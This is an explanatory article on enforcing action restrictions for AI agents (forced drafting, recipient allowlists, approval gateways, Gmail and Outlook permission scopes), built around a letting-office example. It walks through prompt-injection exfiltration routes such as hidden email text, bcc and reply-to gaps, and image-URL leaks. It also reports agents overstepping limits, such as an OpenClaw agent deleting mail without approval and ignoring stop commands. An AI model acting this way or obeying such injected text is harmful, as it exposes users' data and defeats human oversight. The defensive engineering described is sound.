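# Action restrictions for AI agents: forced drafting, recipient allowlists and human approval

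## What is an action restriction, and why limit the action instead of instructing the model?

An action restriction is a rule, enforced by software outside an AI model, that limits what an AI agent can do without review. An agent here means a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending email, deleting files or moving money. Restrictions take several forms. Under forced drafting, the agent can write a message but only a person can send it. A recipient allowlist specifies the only addresses the agent can contact. An approval request pauses an action until a person allows or refuses it.

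Agents with this kind of access are now ordinary consumer software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, appeared in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) says it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox, calendar and chat apps. The article also says that established assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do the same things.

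### How one email leaves the agent

In an invented example, a property manager gives an AI assistant access to the office mailbox. The mailbox contains bank details that tenants sent in to get their deposits back. The assistant replies to tenants, contractors such as the plumber, and new enquirers, whose addresses the office hasn't seen before.

The plumber writes to ask when he can get into flat 4, and the manager tells the assistant to deal with it. The software around the model passes it her instruction and a list of available tools, such as one that reads messages and one that sends them. The model outputs a request to read the plumber's message, and the software fetches the message and adds its text to the conversation. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool, in this case the sending tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body as its arguments.

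At this point the message has not been sent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise has the code run "on the application side". The software now reads the arguments, logs in to the mail service with the office's credentials and submits the message, which the mail service delivers to the plumber. The delivered message is the effect of the call. In *Kairos*, which describes a monitor they built for agents, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) count an outgoing operation as an effect if releasing it makes it observable from outside, and they treat it as irreversible from that moment.

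A rule can act at several points on this route. The software can leave the sending tool off the list. It can keep a stranger's message out of the model's context, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls a mediated read. The mail service can give the assistant an account that saves drafts but cannot send. The most information is available between the tool call and its execution, when the recipient and full text are known and the message has not been sent. An enforcement point there is a gateway if every call passes through it and the agent cannot alter it.

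Intercepting every call is difficult. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and a record of those calls normally reaches the customer's software only afterwards, so a gateway in the property manager's software could not block them individually. An agent that can write and run scripts can also bypass the gateway, because a script can open a network connection without using the sending tool. Hempel and colleagues therefore placed their monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts both appear as the same file and network operations.

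### The four answers a gateway can give

| Answer | What happens to the call | In the property manager's office |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The gateway runs it at once | The assistant opens the plumber's message |
| Refuse | The gateway drops it and tells the agent so | The assistant tries to send a tenant's bank details to an unknown address |
| Hold as a draft | The gateway stores the message, and a person later edits, sends or discards it | The assistant answers a new enquirer |
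| Ask a person | The action waits until someone allows or refuses it | The assistant wants to delete 300 old messages |

The last two answers both involve a reviewer, the person who checks the draft or decides on the request. A draft replaces the risky action with a harmless one (saving some text), and the reviewer can rewrite the message before sending it. With an approval request, the reviewer approves or rejects the action as the agent proposed it. Deleting 300 messages has no natural draft form, so only the approval request, of the two, is suitable.

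Hempel and colleagues' monitor can release, refuse or defer an effect. A deferred effect is held until a language model or a human decides on it. They tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks among routine assistant tasks. With a strict version that could not defer and refused anything it couldn't clear under its policy, the agent completed 42.7% of the harmless tasks. With deferral, it completed 85.1%, and the attack success rate did not rise by more than run-to-run noise. A language model decided the deferred cases, so the test did not measure how well a human reviewer would do.

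A fixed policy usually determines what happens to each proposed tool call. *ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence, and cites Progent, whose policy specifies which tool calls are permitted. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gateway with rules that tool responses cannot rewrite. Before a tool runs, the gateway checks that the call has an approval and uses up that approval, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

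### Two causes of harm

An assistant can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. It can send flat 4's deposit statement to flat 14, promise an enquirer a parking space that the building doesn't have, or take "hold off on the plumber" as an instruction to cancel him. Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent at Meta, asked a technical question on an internal forum, posted flawed advice to the whole forum instead of replying privately.

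The other cause is someone who deliberately tries to manipulate the assistant. Suppose an enquirer's email about a two-bedroom flat contains invisible text telling the assistant to send all tenants' bank details to a certain address. This is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. Hempel and colleagues explain that it works because everything the agent reads enters the same context as the user's instructions, with no systematic separation between commands and data. If the assistant complies, the result is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

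UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, cites EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot exfiltrate files. Attackers can also use channels other than email. Krebs on Security reports that in January 2026 someone put an instruction in the title of a bug report for the coding assistant Cline. An AI agent that sorted such reports processed it, and after several further exploits a rogue copy of OpenClaw ended up on thousands of machines. Krebs also relays the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents with what he calls the lethal trifecta, which is private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The property manager's assistant has all three because its job requires them.

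An error and an attack can produce the same tool call. If a model tries to email a tenant's bank details to a stranger, the gateway receives the same call whether the model mixed up two addresses or followed a hidden instruction. A rule that refuses the call works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the cause.

This helps because the cause can be hard to establish even afterwards. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*, a reporter asked an agent that was promoting an event which other journalists it had contacted. The agent declined, citing confidentiality, but when he asked for the raw logs of its actions, it sent him the names and some of the correspondence. This could be called manipulation by the reporter or a mistake by the agent about what logs contain. The student who ran the project said that his agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.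 In either case, forced drafting would have put the reply in front of a person before it was sent.

Restrictions can also help when there is no attacker. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short, fixed checks on tool arguments and database contents, and found that they could raise the share of benchmark tasks an agent completed. The checks blocked policy violations that would otherwise have silently corrupted the records and made the task unrecoverable.

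Because an action restriction applies regardless of why the agent acts, it can also let mistakes through. A rule about recipients doesn't block the reply with the invented parking space, since the enquirer is exactly the person the assistant should answer. Hempel and colleagues therefore distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that nothing leaves without passing the monitor, and they guarantee it whatever the agent does, provided the isolation itself holds. Authorization means that the monitor releases the right things, and for that they offer measurements instead of a guarantee.

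### Why an instruction is not a restriction

Telling the model never to send out bank details and always to show the user the draft first would be much easier than restricting its actions. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, relied on an instruction of this kind.

On 23 February 2026, Yue described on X what OpenClaw had done to her inbox. The post drew close to 10 million views by Fortune's (2026) count, and Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context, and when a session nears that limit, the surrounding software compacts it by replacing older text with a summary.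 By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction. The agent started clearing the mailbox in bulk. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes.

In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails" and had since added her rule to its memory file as a hard rule. But a rule in a memory file is still text for the model to read, just like her first instruction.

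The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) qualifies its entry with "reportedly".

Controlled tests make her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent much the same job and the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction, but made unapproved deletions in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. The study tested only one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, but other models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar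 and colleagues (2026) examined frontier models and real coding sessions. They found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than specifications of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas a rule the user typed once may exist only in the conversation.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models organisational rules, such as never to email anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was still in the context. After compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke such rules in 30% of trials overall. In a smaller test on three models, compaction no longer led to violations when the rule was in the system message, the operator's standing text, which the software preserved.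 Anyone who depends on a written rule should therefore put it there.

That keeps the rule in front of the model, but the model still has to follow it. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. This is hard to reconcile with Chen's result of zero. One possible reason is that the summary could also distort the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues print, it had turned "suggest deletions" into deleting promotional and spam mail, so the repeated rule conflicted with a plan to delete. Instructions are even less reliable under prompt injection, because the attacker's text influences the same model that has to follow them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, judge that better prompts and training give some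 protection but no guarantees. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger consequential actions.

A gateway that required a person's approval for every deletion would have kept Yue's rule in its own configuration, where compaction could not remove it. Her screenshots show the agent typing commands to a mail program, so the gateway would have had to check those commands. If it had checked only a tool named "delete email", it would have missed the deletions. Instructions are still useful for requesting a polite tone or accurate facts, and a model that follows them leaves fewer actions for the gateway to stop.

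### Least privilege and complete mediation

The underlying ideas in computer security date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, reprinted for a university course in Levchenko (2017), *Principles*. One of them, least privilege, means that every program runs with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. They say its main benefit is that it limits the damage from "an accident or error", so even then the case for it did not rest on attackers alone. Another, complete mediation, means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* applies this to agents by requiring that the model reach its tools and any untrusted sources only through a monitor. An agent can fail this condition if, for example, it has a browser that the monitor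 doesn't control.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to start from no access and list what is permitted, because a mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. A recipient allowlist for email follows the same reasoning. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that must be followed before access is granted, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. An approval request does something similar.

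Least privilege alone does not protect the property manager, because the assistant has to read bank details to return deposits and write to strangers to let flats. An injected instruction can make the agent do harm using only the authority it legitimately holds, which security researchers call a confused deputy problem. The gateway therefore has to check each message or pass it to someone who can.

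## How does forced drafting work, and where must it be enforced?

Forced drafting splits sending a message into two steps, preparing it and releasing it, and lets the agent do only the first. The agent fills in the recipient, subject and body, then calls a tool that saves the message to the mail service's Drafts folder. A person later opens the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends or discards it. Sending uses the person's login, which the agent does not have.

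If nobody reviews a draft, it isn't sent, which limits the harm from the agent's mistakes. Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, says that a bad draft takes one click to fix, whereas an unreviewed message reaches a real inbox and cannot be recalled. But good messages also have to wait, so a tenant who reports a leak on Friday evening gets no answer until someone opens the Drafts folder.

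Mail services already let apps handle drafting and sending as separate steps. Through Microsoft's programming interface for Outlook, an app can create a draft, add to it and send it later, but it can also create and send a message in a single action. The builder has to block that single action, and can try to do so in the prompt, the tool list, the permissions or a gateway.

### The prompt and the tool list

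The easiest way to force drafting is to instruct the model to write drafts and never send them, but this has all the weaknesses that Yue's inbox showed. Nylas treats such rules only as an extra layer. For an agent that drafts replies for review, it recommends granting permission only to create drafts and enforcing that limit through the agent's credential.

A builder can also leave the send tool off the list the model receives. This is a stronger restriction than an instruction not to send, because the model has no sending tool to call, even if it badly misreads the conversation. But whoever runs the tools can change the list.

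Google offers Gmail tools to AI applications through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting such applications to outside software. An earlier version of Google's setup guide listed a tool for creating drafts but none for sending. Scalekit's *Gmail MCP Server*, from a company that sells login software for agents, reports 23 tools in October 2026, still with none for sending. Google's newer guide lists send_message, reply and forward tools.

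An application normally reads the tool list from the server, so an assistant that someone connected in the summer of 2026 for drafting could since have gained three ways to send mail. Google has the server ask the user for approval before a send, so mail shouldn't go out without the user seeing it, but a builder who wanted drafts now gets approval requests as well. The documentation can also lag behind the tools. Google's overview of all its Workspace servers continued to mention only draft creation. Scalekit advises querying the server for its current list.

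A second problem existed even while the server could only draft. The setup guide told users to grant the assistant the gmail.compose permission, which covers more than drafts.

### What the mail permissions allow

When someone connects an app to their mailbox, the mail service issues a token, which the app presents with each request. The token carries permissions, which Google calls scopes. The service refuses any request that the permissions don't cover, whether it comes from a listed tool or a script the agent wrote. Withholding a permission therefore limits the agent much more firmly than withholding a tool.

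| Permission | Create drafts | Send mail | Delete received mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.compose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | Yes | No |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | To the trash only |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | Yes | No |

Any token that lets an agent save a draft in Gmail also lets it send that draft. Google's list of Gmail scopes has none for drafts alone. Google describes the gmail.compose scope as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails", and its reference for the call that sends an existing draft lists gmail.compose as an accepted scope. Google does offer a scope for sending without drafting.

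Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending mail. It states that Mail.ReadWrite does "not include permission to send mail", and an app needs Mail.Send to send even an existing draft. An agent with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send can create drafts, but the mail service will refuse every attempt to send.

Mail.ReadWrite is the least powerful permission that lets an app create an Outlook draft, but it also lets the app delete mail. An agent like Yue's could have used it to clear her inbox, so a builder who wants to allow drafts but not deletions needs a gateway on Outlook too. The delegated version of the permission lets an app act for one signed-in user, which is all a drafting assistant for one person needs. The application version gives access to every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it.

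Other permissions can let an app send mail indirectly. An app with MailboxSettings.ReadWrite can create inbox rules that forward incoming messages to another address, even though Microsoft describes this permission, too, as excluding permission to send. Administrators can block automatic forwarding to outsiders, but a builder shouldn't assume that they have. An app with calendar access can send text by adding people to an event, because Outlook emails them an invitation containing whatever the app wrote in it.

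### A drafts-only setup in practice

For Outlook, the builder requests delegated Mail.ReadWrite and leaves out Mail.Send, mailbox settings and calendar writing. For Gmail, no choice of scopes is enough to force drafting, so the builder has to put a gateway between the agent and Gmail. The gateway keeps the Gmail token and offers the agent an operation that saves a draft but none that sends one. The agent gets a separate credential that works only at the gateway. A script the agent writes can't use the Gmail token because the agent never has it.

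Scalekit sells a gateway of this kind. It gives the agent a credential that is valid for one user and one server and lasts an hour by default, but the builder still chooses the tools. Scalekit's sample configuration includes gmail_send_draft, so anyone who copied it for a drafts-only assistant would also give the assistant the ability to send those drafts. Scalekit does advise requiring a person's approval for that tool.

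Forced drafting is more secure on Outlook than on Gmail. A gateway for Gmail holds a token that can send, so a bug in the gateway, or an intruder on the machine that runs it, can still cause a send. On Outlook the token itself cannot send, so even a faulty gateway cannot use it to send mail. Where a mail service offers a permission that allows drafting but not sending, it makes sense to use that permission and have the gateway enforce any restrictions that the permission is too coarse to express.

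Users can also easily grant more access than they intend at setup. Scalekit reports that Google's server advertises wider scopes than its guide asked for at the time, including gmail.send and full mailbox access, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex prefers the advertised scopes. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user fix the scopes in its configuration. In either case, the consent screen shows what the user is about to grant. A more reliable check is to try sending a test message with the credential the agent will have. If the message arrives, the credential does not restrict the agent to drafting.

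### Effects a draft can have before anyone sends it

Saving a draft already changes something, namely the contents of a mailbox. Usually this is harmless, but not always.

A draft in a shared mailbox can leak data without being sent. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite.Shared permission lets an app write in mailboxes that other people share with the user. Suppose the letting office has a shared mailbox that a temporary worker can also open. If a hidden instruction gets the assistant to list all tenants' bank details in a draft there, the worker can read them. A document that an agent drafts in a folder open to outsiders can leak data in the same way.

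Automations can also release what an agent drafts. Mail services and companies such as Nylas can notify other software when something in an account changes, and Nylas recommends these notifications as an independent record of what an agent did. The office may also have connected them to workflows that act on the change. A workflow might copy every new item in the mailbox to the accountant's system, or send whatever appears in a folder named "Ready". In the second case, the workflow holds the release credential, so an agent that can put a message in the folder can send mail.

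Opening a draft can also leak data, even if the reviewer never sends it. A formatted email can include an image stored on another server, and an agent under an attacker's control could write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends in a tenant's account number. If the reviewer's mail program loads images when she opens the draft, it requests that address, and the attacker's server receives the number. Some mail programs don't load such images. Others fetch them through an intermediary, which hides the reader's location but can still pass on the data in the address.

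A builder can prevent most of this by having the gateway save drafts as plain text in a folder that only the reviewer can open and that no automation monitors. Plain-text drafts lack the office's logo and formatted signature, but the manager's mail program may be able to add them back when she sends.

### What a reviewer can miss

A person who reviews a draft tends to read the text of the message and may not check the recipients. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that an agent creating a Gmail draft can fill in the copy and blind-copy fields. A blind-copy address is easy to overlook because a mail program may collapse the recipients into one short line. If the agent adds a stranger's address there, a reviewer who checks only the text could approve a correct letter about a tenant's deposit and send it to that stranger too.

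When the agent drafts a reply with this tool, the draft includes the original message. If the agent also adds a recipient, that person receives everything in the original message. A manager may approve the draft after reading a few new sentences, without scrolling down to check a much longer original.

The tool also accepts a formatted and a plain version of the body, because an email can contain both and the recipient's program chooses which to show. The two versions don't have to match, so the manager could read a polite formatted letter while the plain version holds a list of account numbers. Some mail programs rebuild the plain version when a person edits and sends the draft, which would remove the list, but relying on that is risky.

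Links can mislead in a similar way. A link may read "View the flat" while its address contains encoded private data, which reaches the server when the recipient clicks. An attachment may have an innocent name but the wrong contents. At the time of Google's reference, the tool could not yet attach files to drafts. For large files, Google suggests inserting a link to Drive, its file storage, but a linked file can change after the reviewer has looked at it.

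A draft can change after a manager reads it and before she sends it, unless the system ties her decision to the exact text. Google's server now includes a tool for updating drafts, and an Outlook app with Mail.ReadWrite can edit them too. Outlook apps can also change the subject, body and recipients of messages that have already arrived. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), the company will begin to block this on 31 December 2026 unless an administrator has granted a special permission. Until then, an agent could alter the email that the manager checks its draft against.

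The gateway can help the reviewer by refusing blind copies, marking every recipient who wasn't in the original conversation, and showing full link addresses. These measures don't ensure that the reviewer reads what is shown.

### One tenant reply from start to finish

The tenant of flat 4 has moved out and emails to ask when she will get her deposit back. Her former partner, who once shared the flat, is still cc'd from an old conversation. The office uses Outlook, and the office's AI assistant has the delegated Mail.ReadWrite permission behind a gateway.

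1. The property manager tells the assistant to answer. It reads the tenant's message and the deposit record.
2. The model calls the drafting tool. It addresses the reply to the tenant, keeps the partner in copy, and writes that £1,150 will arrive on Friday in her account, whose number it gives in full.
3. The gateway checks that the call creates a draft, converts the body to plain text and saves the message in the manager's Drafts folder. The mail service returns an identifier for the draft. The assistant reports that a reply is ready for review, and it should avoid saying that it has replied, because the manager might then never open the folder.
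4. The manager opens the draft. She removes the partner, cuts the account number to its last four digits, and changes Friday to the fourteenth, since the bank needs longer.
5. She presses send. Outlook sends the message under her login, and the tenant receives it.

None of the three problems in the original draft required an attacker. The partner was a legitimate participant in the old conversation, so a rule about unknown recipients would probably have allowed the reply to go to him. If the model had tried to send the reply itself in the second step, the gateway would have blocked it. If the gateway had failed to, the mail service would have blocked it because the Mail.Send permission was missing. But if the manager had skimmed the draft and pressed send, all three mistakes would have gone out in her name.

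### Drafting outside email

Programmers have long worked this way. Someone who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. It takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. A coding agent can be allowed to open pull requests freely if its credential can't merge them or write to the main version directly. But a draft can have effects before its release. Opening a pull request often starts automatic tests that run the proposed code, and if those tests have access to passwords, malicious code can send the passwords out before anyone reviews it.

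Companies often have one employee enter a payment and another release it. The bank checks that two different logins took part, so the rule holds even if the company's software fails. In many such systems, if the amount is wrong, the second person can't correct it and has to reject the payment so the first person can enter it again. An agent can enter payments for a person to release. The protection disappears if the agent can also use that person's login, which is a real risk when it runs on their computer with the browser signed in.

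For changes to servers and networks, the equivalent of a draft is a dry run. Terraform, a tool that builds such infrastructure from configuration files, can print and save a plan of what it would create, change or destroy. A person reads the plan and then has Terraform carry it out. If the recorded state of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the plan. Email has no such check, so a draft promising a tenant the last parking space can still be sent after a colleague has given the space away.

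Nylas recommends a dry run for email too, if a company eventually wants to let an agent send without review. The agent first works in draft-only mode for at least 14 days, and a single wrong message in that time means it isn't ready. Then the company runs the whole sending process with the final send call disabled, and compares at least 100 messages with what a human would have approved.

These are a vendor's rules of thumb, and the second is weaker than it sounds. If an agent makes no mistake in 100 representative messages, its true error rate could still be about 3% (the usual 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of trials). Nylas suggests starting with a limit of 200 messages a day, at which a 3% error rate would mean six wrong messages a day. A trial on drafts needs many more messages to show that an agent is good than to show that it is bad.

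### Delayed send and undo

A delayed send gives a person time to stop a message, but unlike a draft, the message goes out if nobody acts. Gmail's Undo Send, for example, delays a message by up to 30 seconds and is designed for someone who notices a mistake just after pressing the button. An agent may finish a message while its user is asleep or in a meeting, and even a user who is watching, as Yue was, may not manage to stop it in time.

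Longer delays help only if the person knows that a message is waiting and can stop it without the agent's cooperation. Under those conditions, a delay can suit routine mail for which lateness is worse than an occasional error, such as a reminder about tomorrow's boiler inspection, but not messages containing bank details.

Undo comes later still, after the action has taken effect, and works well for changes inside the mailbox. In Google's tool list, the tools for trashing a message, labelling it and marking it as spam each have a counterpart that reverses the change. The sending tool has none, because a sent message is already in a mailbox the sender doesn't control.

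Permissions can keep deletions reversible. Gmail's gmail.modify scope lets an app move messages to the trash, but an app needs the full-access scope to delete them immediately and permanently. An agent without full access can still trash messages the owner wants, but she can restore them if she notices before Gmail empties the trash.

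## How does a recipient allowlist work, and which list suits which task?

Forced drafting requires a person to review every message, even a monthly reminder to the same tenants. A recipient allowlist lets the agent send a message without review if every recipient is on the list.

Without an allowlist, anything that influences the model can influence who receives the mail. Microsoft (2026) describes this as a common misconfiguration in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The agent picks the recipient and the text at run time, and builders often leave the recipient field unrestricted.

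### The check, step by step

The gateway runs this check on every message the model proposes:

```
destinations = to + cc + bcc + reply-to
replace each group address with its members
normalise every address
if there are no destinations, or one cannot be read or expanded:
    refuse
if every destination is on the list:
    allow
otherwise:
    hold for a person, or refuse
```

Normalising an address means putting it into a standard form, for example by removing stray spaces and making all letters lowercase, so that harmless differences don't cause a refusal. The reply-to field is included because it tells the recipient's mail program where to send answers. If the agent sets it to a stranger's address, the tenant still gets the message, but her reply goes to the stranger, usually with the original text quoted below.

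An allowlist works only if it checks every address field. A guide from Nylas tells builders to reject any "to", "cc" or "bcc" address that isn't approved, but its sample code checks only the "to" addresses. An agent built with that code could blind-copy strangers. Another Nylas sample checks all three fields, but not "reply-to".

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a similar gap. The system generates rules for each task that limit where an agent can send data. For email, the rules restrict only the main recipient field, because the software can't constrain lists such as cc and bcc. The paper reports that no attack succeeded against one model on AgentDyn, a benchmark that plants attacks in shopping, coding and everyday tasks. That result covers only the benchmark's own attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap could try sending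 data by bcc.

The word "every" in the pseudocode also matters. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that run on the company's platform and check all recipients, including hidden ones. But the "is not" condition matches only when no recipient has the specified value. Suppose a builder blocks mail whose recipient domain "is not" the office's own. By that definition, the rule wouldn't block a message sent to a colleague and blind-copied to a stranger, because one recipient is at the office.

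### What to do with an unlisted address

The gateway should refuse or hold any address it doesn't recognise, but products differ in what they do while the list is empty. AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, explains in *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* that an allow list takes effect only once it has an entry, so a new inbox can write to anyone. Sluice's *Recipient Rules*, part of a mail filter for agents, are off by default because each organisation has to supply its own list. By contrast, Summers and colleagues block every send if the user's task authorises no recipient, because their rule then compares the address with a placeholder that no real address matches.

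When only some recipients are on the list, the gateway should refuse the whole message. An email add-on from META-INF for the issue tracker Jira instead removes forbidden recipients at delivery. If an agent sent the message, it might then wrongly report that everyone received it.

Some designs treat unlisted addresses differently from known bad ones. The interceptor in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) extracts the destination from any call that writes or shares data, then runs the call if the destination is trusted and blocks it if untrusted. It also uses a separate model call to compare proposed content with private records. A simpler gateway can hold uncertain cases as drafts.

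The wording of a refusal affects how much work the agent completes. Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a broken rule, and attacks almost never succeeded under any of them. Ending the session at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%, and a generic warning cut it by 10.5%. A message that specified the broken rule and the allowed sources for valid values raised task success by 6.5%. These tests covered more than email rules, but they suggest that a gateway should return something like "the recipient must be a current tenant or a listed contractor" instead of a bare error.

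### Kinds of list

| List | Who can add an entry | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | Whoever edits the gateway's configuration | Get an address added once, and receive mail until someone removes it |
| Whole domains | The same person, plus whoever hands out mailboxes at the domain | Obtain any mailbox there |
| Address book | The user, her mail program, and any app that can edit contacts | Trick the agent into saving a contact, then into writing to it |
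| Participants of the thread | Anyone who writes to the office, and anyone they copy in | Write in and wait for the reply |
| Recipients the user named for this task | The user | Nothing through a planted email; they would have to deceive the user |
| Ask on first contact | The reviewer who approves the first message | Get one careless approval, and receive later messages without one |

A fixed list is the easiest kind to reason about. Maester's *MT.1116*, a test for risky agent configurations, recommends one for any agent that must send email. But a list filled from other records can change whenever those records do. AgentMail's documentation suggests a short script that adds every existing customer to the list. If the letting office did this and its website created a customer record for everyone who filled in a form, a stranger could use the form to get onto the list.

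Domain lists work for companies that have their own email domains, but not for tenants, most of whom probably use Gmail or a similar service. If the office allowed gmail.com, the assistant could write to anyone with a free Gmail account.

An address book is a convenient allowlist because it already exists, but people don't maintain it as a security control. Gmail shows no external-recipient warning for people in the user's contacts, according to a copy of Google's help text published by GoDMARC. A missing warning does little harm if a person is still writing the message. But if the address book is the allowlist, an agent that can add contacts could authorise its own recipients.

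For replies, Nylas recommends that the gateway fetch the original message, read its "from" and "reply-to" fields, and allow only those recipients, so the model writes the body but doesn't choose who gets it. This is narrower than allowing everyone in the thread. In the deposit reply to flat 4, it would have excluded the former partner, who was only cc'd. But the sender controls the "reply-to" field, so a forged message in a tenant's name can send the reply to someone else. The gateway could reduce this risk by holding replies when the "from" and "reply-to" addresses differ.

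A rule that permits replies but not new messages is much weaker than a recipient allowlist. Nylas' platform classifies a message as a reply if the request identifies an earlier message or if the message contains certain headers. The agent may write both the request and the headers, so a message to a stranger can be classified as a reply, and the gateway still has to check the recipient.

Recipients the user names in her instruction are the hardest for an attacker to influence. Summers and colleagues extract them from the instruction alone, before the agent has read any mail. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to forward a colleague's urgent notes to one named person, but one of the notes contains a request to forward the thread to a different address. A model in the Agent-Sentry system judges the action and blocks it because the address came only from the email.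 A simple comparison with the recipient named in the instruction would also have blocked it.

But people often don't name the recipient. "Deal with the plumber" contains no address, so the gateway would have to look him up in the office's own records. If it took the address from his latest email, it would again be relying on the thread.

A system can ask the user to approve a new recipient on first contact instead of refusing to send. FastMCP2 Google Workspace Platform's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* describes a server that sends to listed recipients directly and asks the user to confirm any others. Nylas suggests requiring approval for first contact with a new domain. That would be too broad for the letting office, because approving one enquirer with a Gmail address would approve every enquirer who uses Gmail. Each allowlist entry should be a full address, and it should probably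 expire if the enquirer doesn't become a tenant.

### Who can change the list

The FastMCP2 server has tools for adding and removing allowlist entries as well as for sending mail. If the agent can call the editing tools, a hidden instruction can make it add an address and then write to it. The builder has to withhold the editing tools or require a person's approval for their use.

Lists set at different levels can conflict. In AgentMail, an entry in an inbox's list overrides the organisation's lists, so anyone who can edit the inbox's list can allow an address that the organisation has blocked.

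A list kept by the mail provider is harder for an agent to change or bypass than one in the builder's own code. Mailtrap's *Ability to allowlist recipient domains to prevent potential abuse* (2026) describes a list of up to 20 domains that only the company's support team can set up, and which is meant to hold even if someone steals the sending credentials. A list in the builder's code would not stop the thief, who could contact the mail service directly. Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* describes a similar setting for administrators, and gives the example of a school whose students can write only to staff and other students. The setting also restricts incoming mail, so it would keep strangers' messages from reaching an agent.

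### Three messages at the letting office

Suppose the property manager's gateway has a list of full addresses, taken from the office's records of current tenants and regular contractors.

1. A tenant asks when the boiler inspection is. The assistant replies with the date, the gateway finds her address on the list, and the message goes out at once.
2. Someone has broken into the plumber's mailbox and sends a message about flat 4 with hidden text in it. The text tells the assistant to send all tenants' bank details to an outside address. The assistant complies, but the address isn't on the list and the gateway refuses the call.
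3. A woman who has never written before asks whether the two-bedroom flat is still available. The assistant writes a helpful answer. Her address isn't on the list either, so the gateway refuses that too.

In both the second and third cases, the gateway has only an unlisted address that came from an incoming message. The address doesn't show whether it belongs to a thief or a future tenant.

A list of thread participants would get these three cases right. It would allow a reply to the enquirer, who sent the message the assistant is answering, and block the thief's outside address, which is not in the thread. But the thief could pose as an enquirer and hide text in his message asking for the bank details in the reply. The gateway would allow that reply because he had started the thread.

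An allowlist suits an agent whose recipients are known before the task begins, such as one that reminds tenants of inspections or sends a weekly report to the owner. An agent whose job is to answer strangers can't have a complete list. For sales tools, Nylas advises replacing the domain check with volume caps, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. The letting office can still keep the list for tenants and contractors and turn every other message into a draft, so the manager reviews only the enquiries.

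The allowlist checks only where a message goes. If the assistant sends flat 4's deposit statement to flat 14, the message passes because flat 14's tenant is on the list.

### Matching errors

Lookalike domains mostly deceive people. If the plumber writes from jones.example, an allowlist that requires an exact match blocks j0nes.example, with a zero, like any other unlisted domain. But the manager could add the wrong domain to the list if she copies it from an incoming message, so she should take new entries from a contract or a phone call.

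Loose matching also makes the software vulnerable. Nylas' rules include a "contains" condition for domains. A rule that allowed any domain containing jones.example would also allow notjones.example, which anyone could register. If the list should cover a subdomain such as mail.jones.example, it is safest to add it as a separate entry, because a company may have handed some of its subdomains to outside services.

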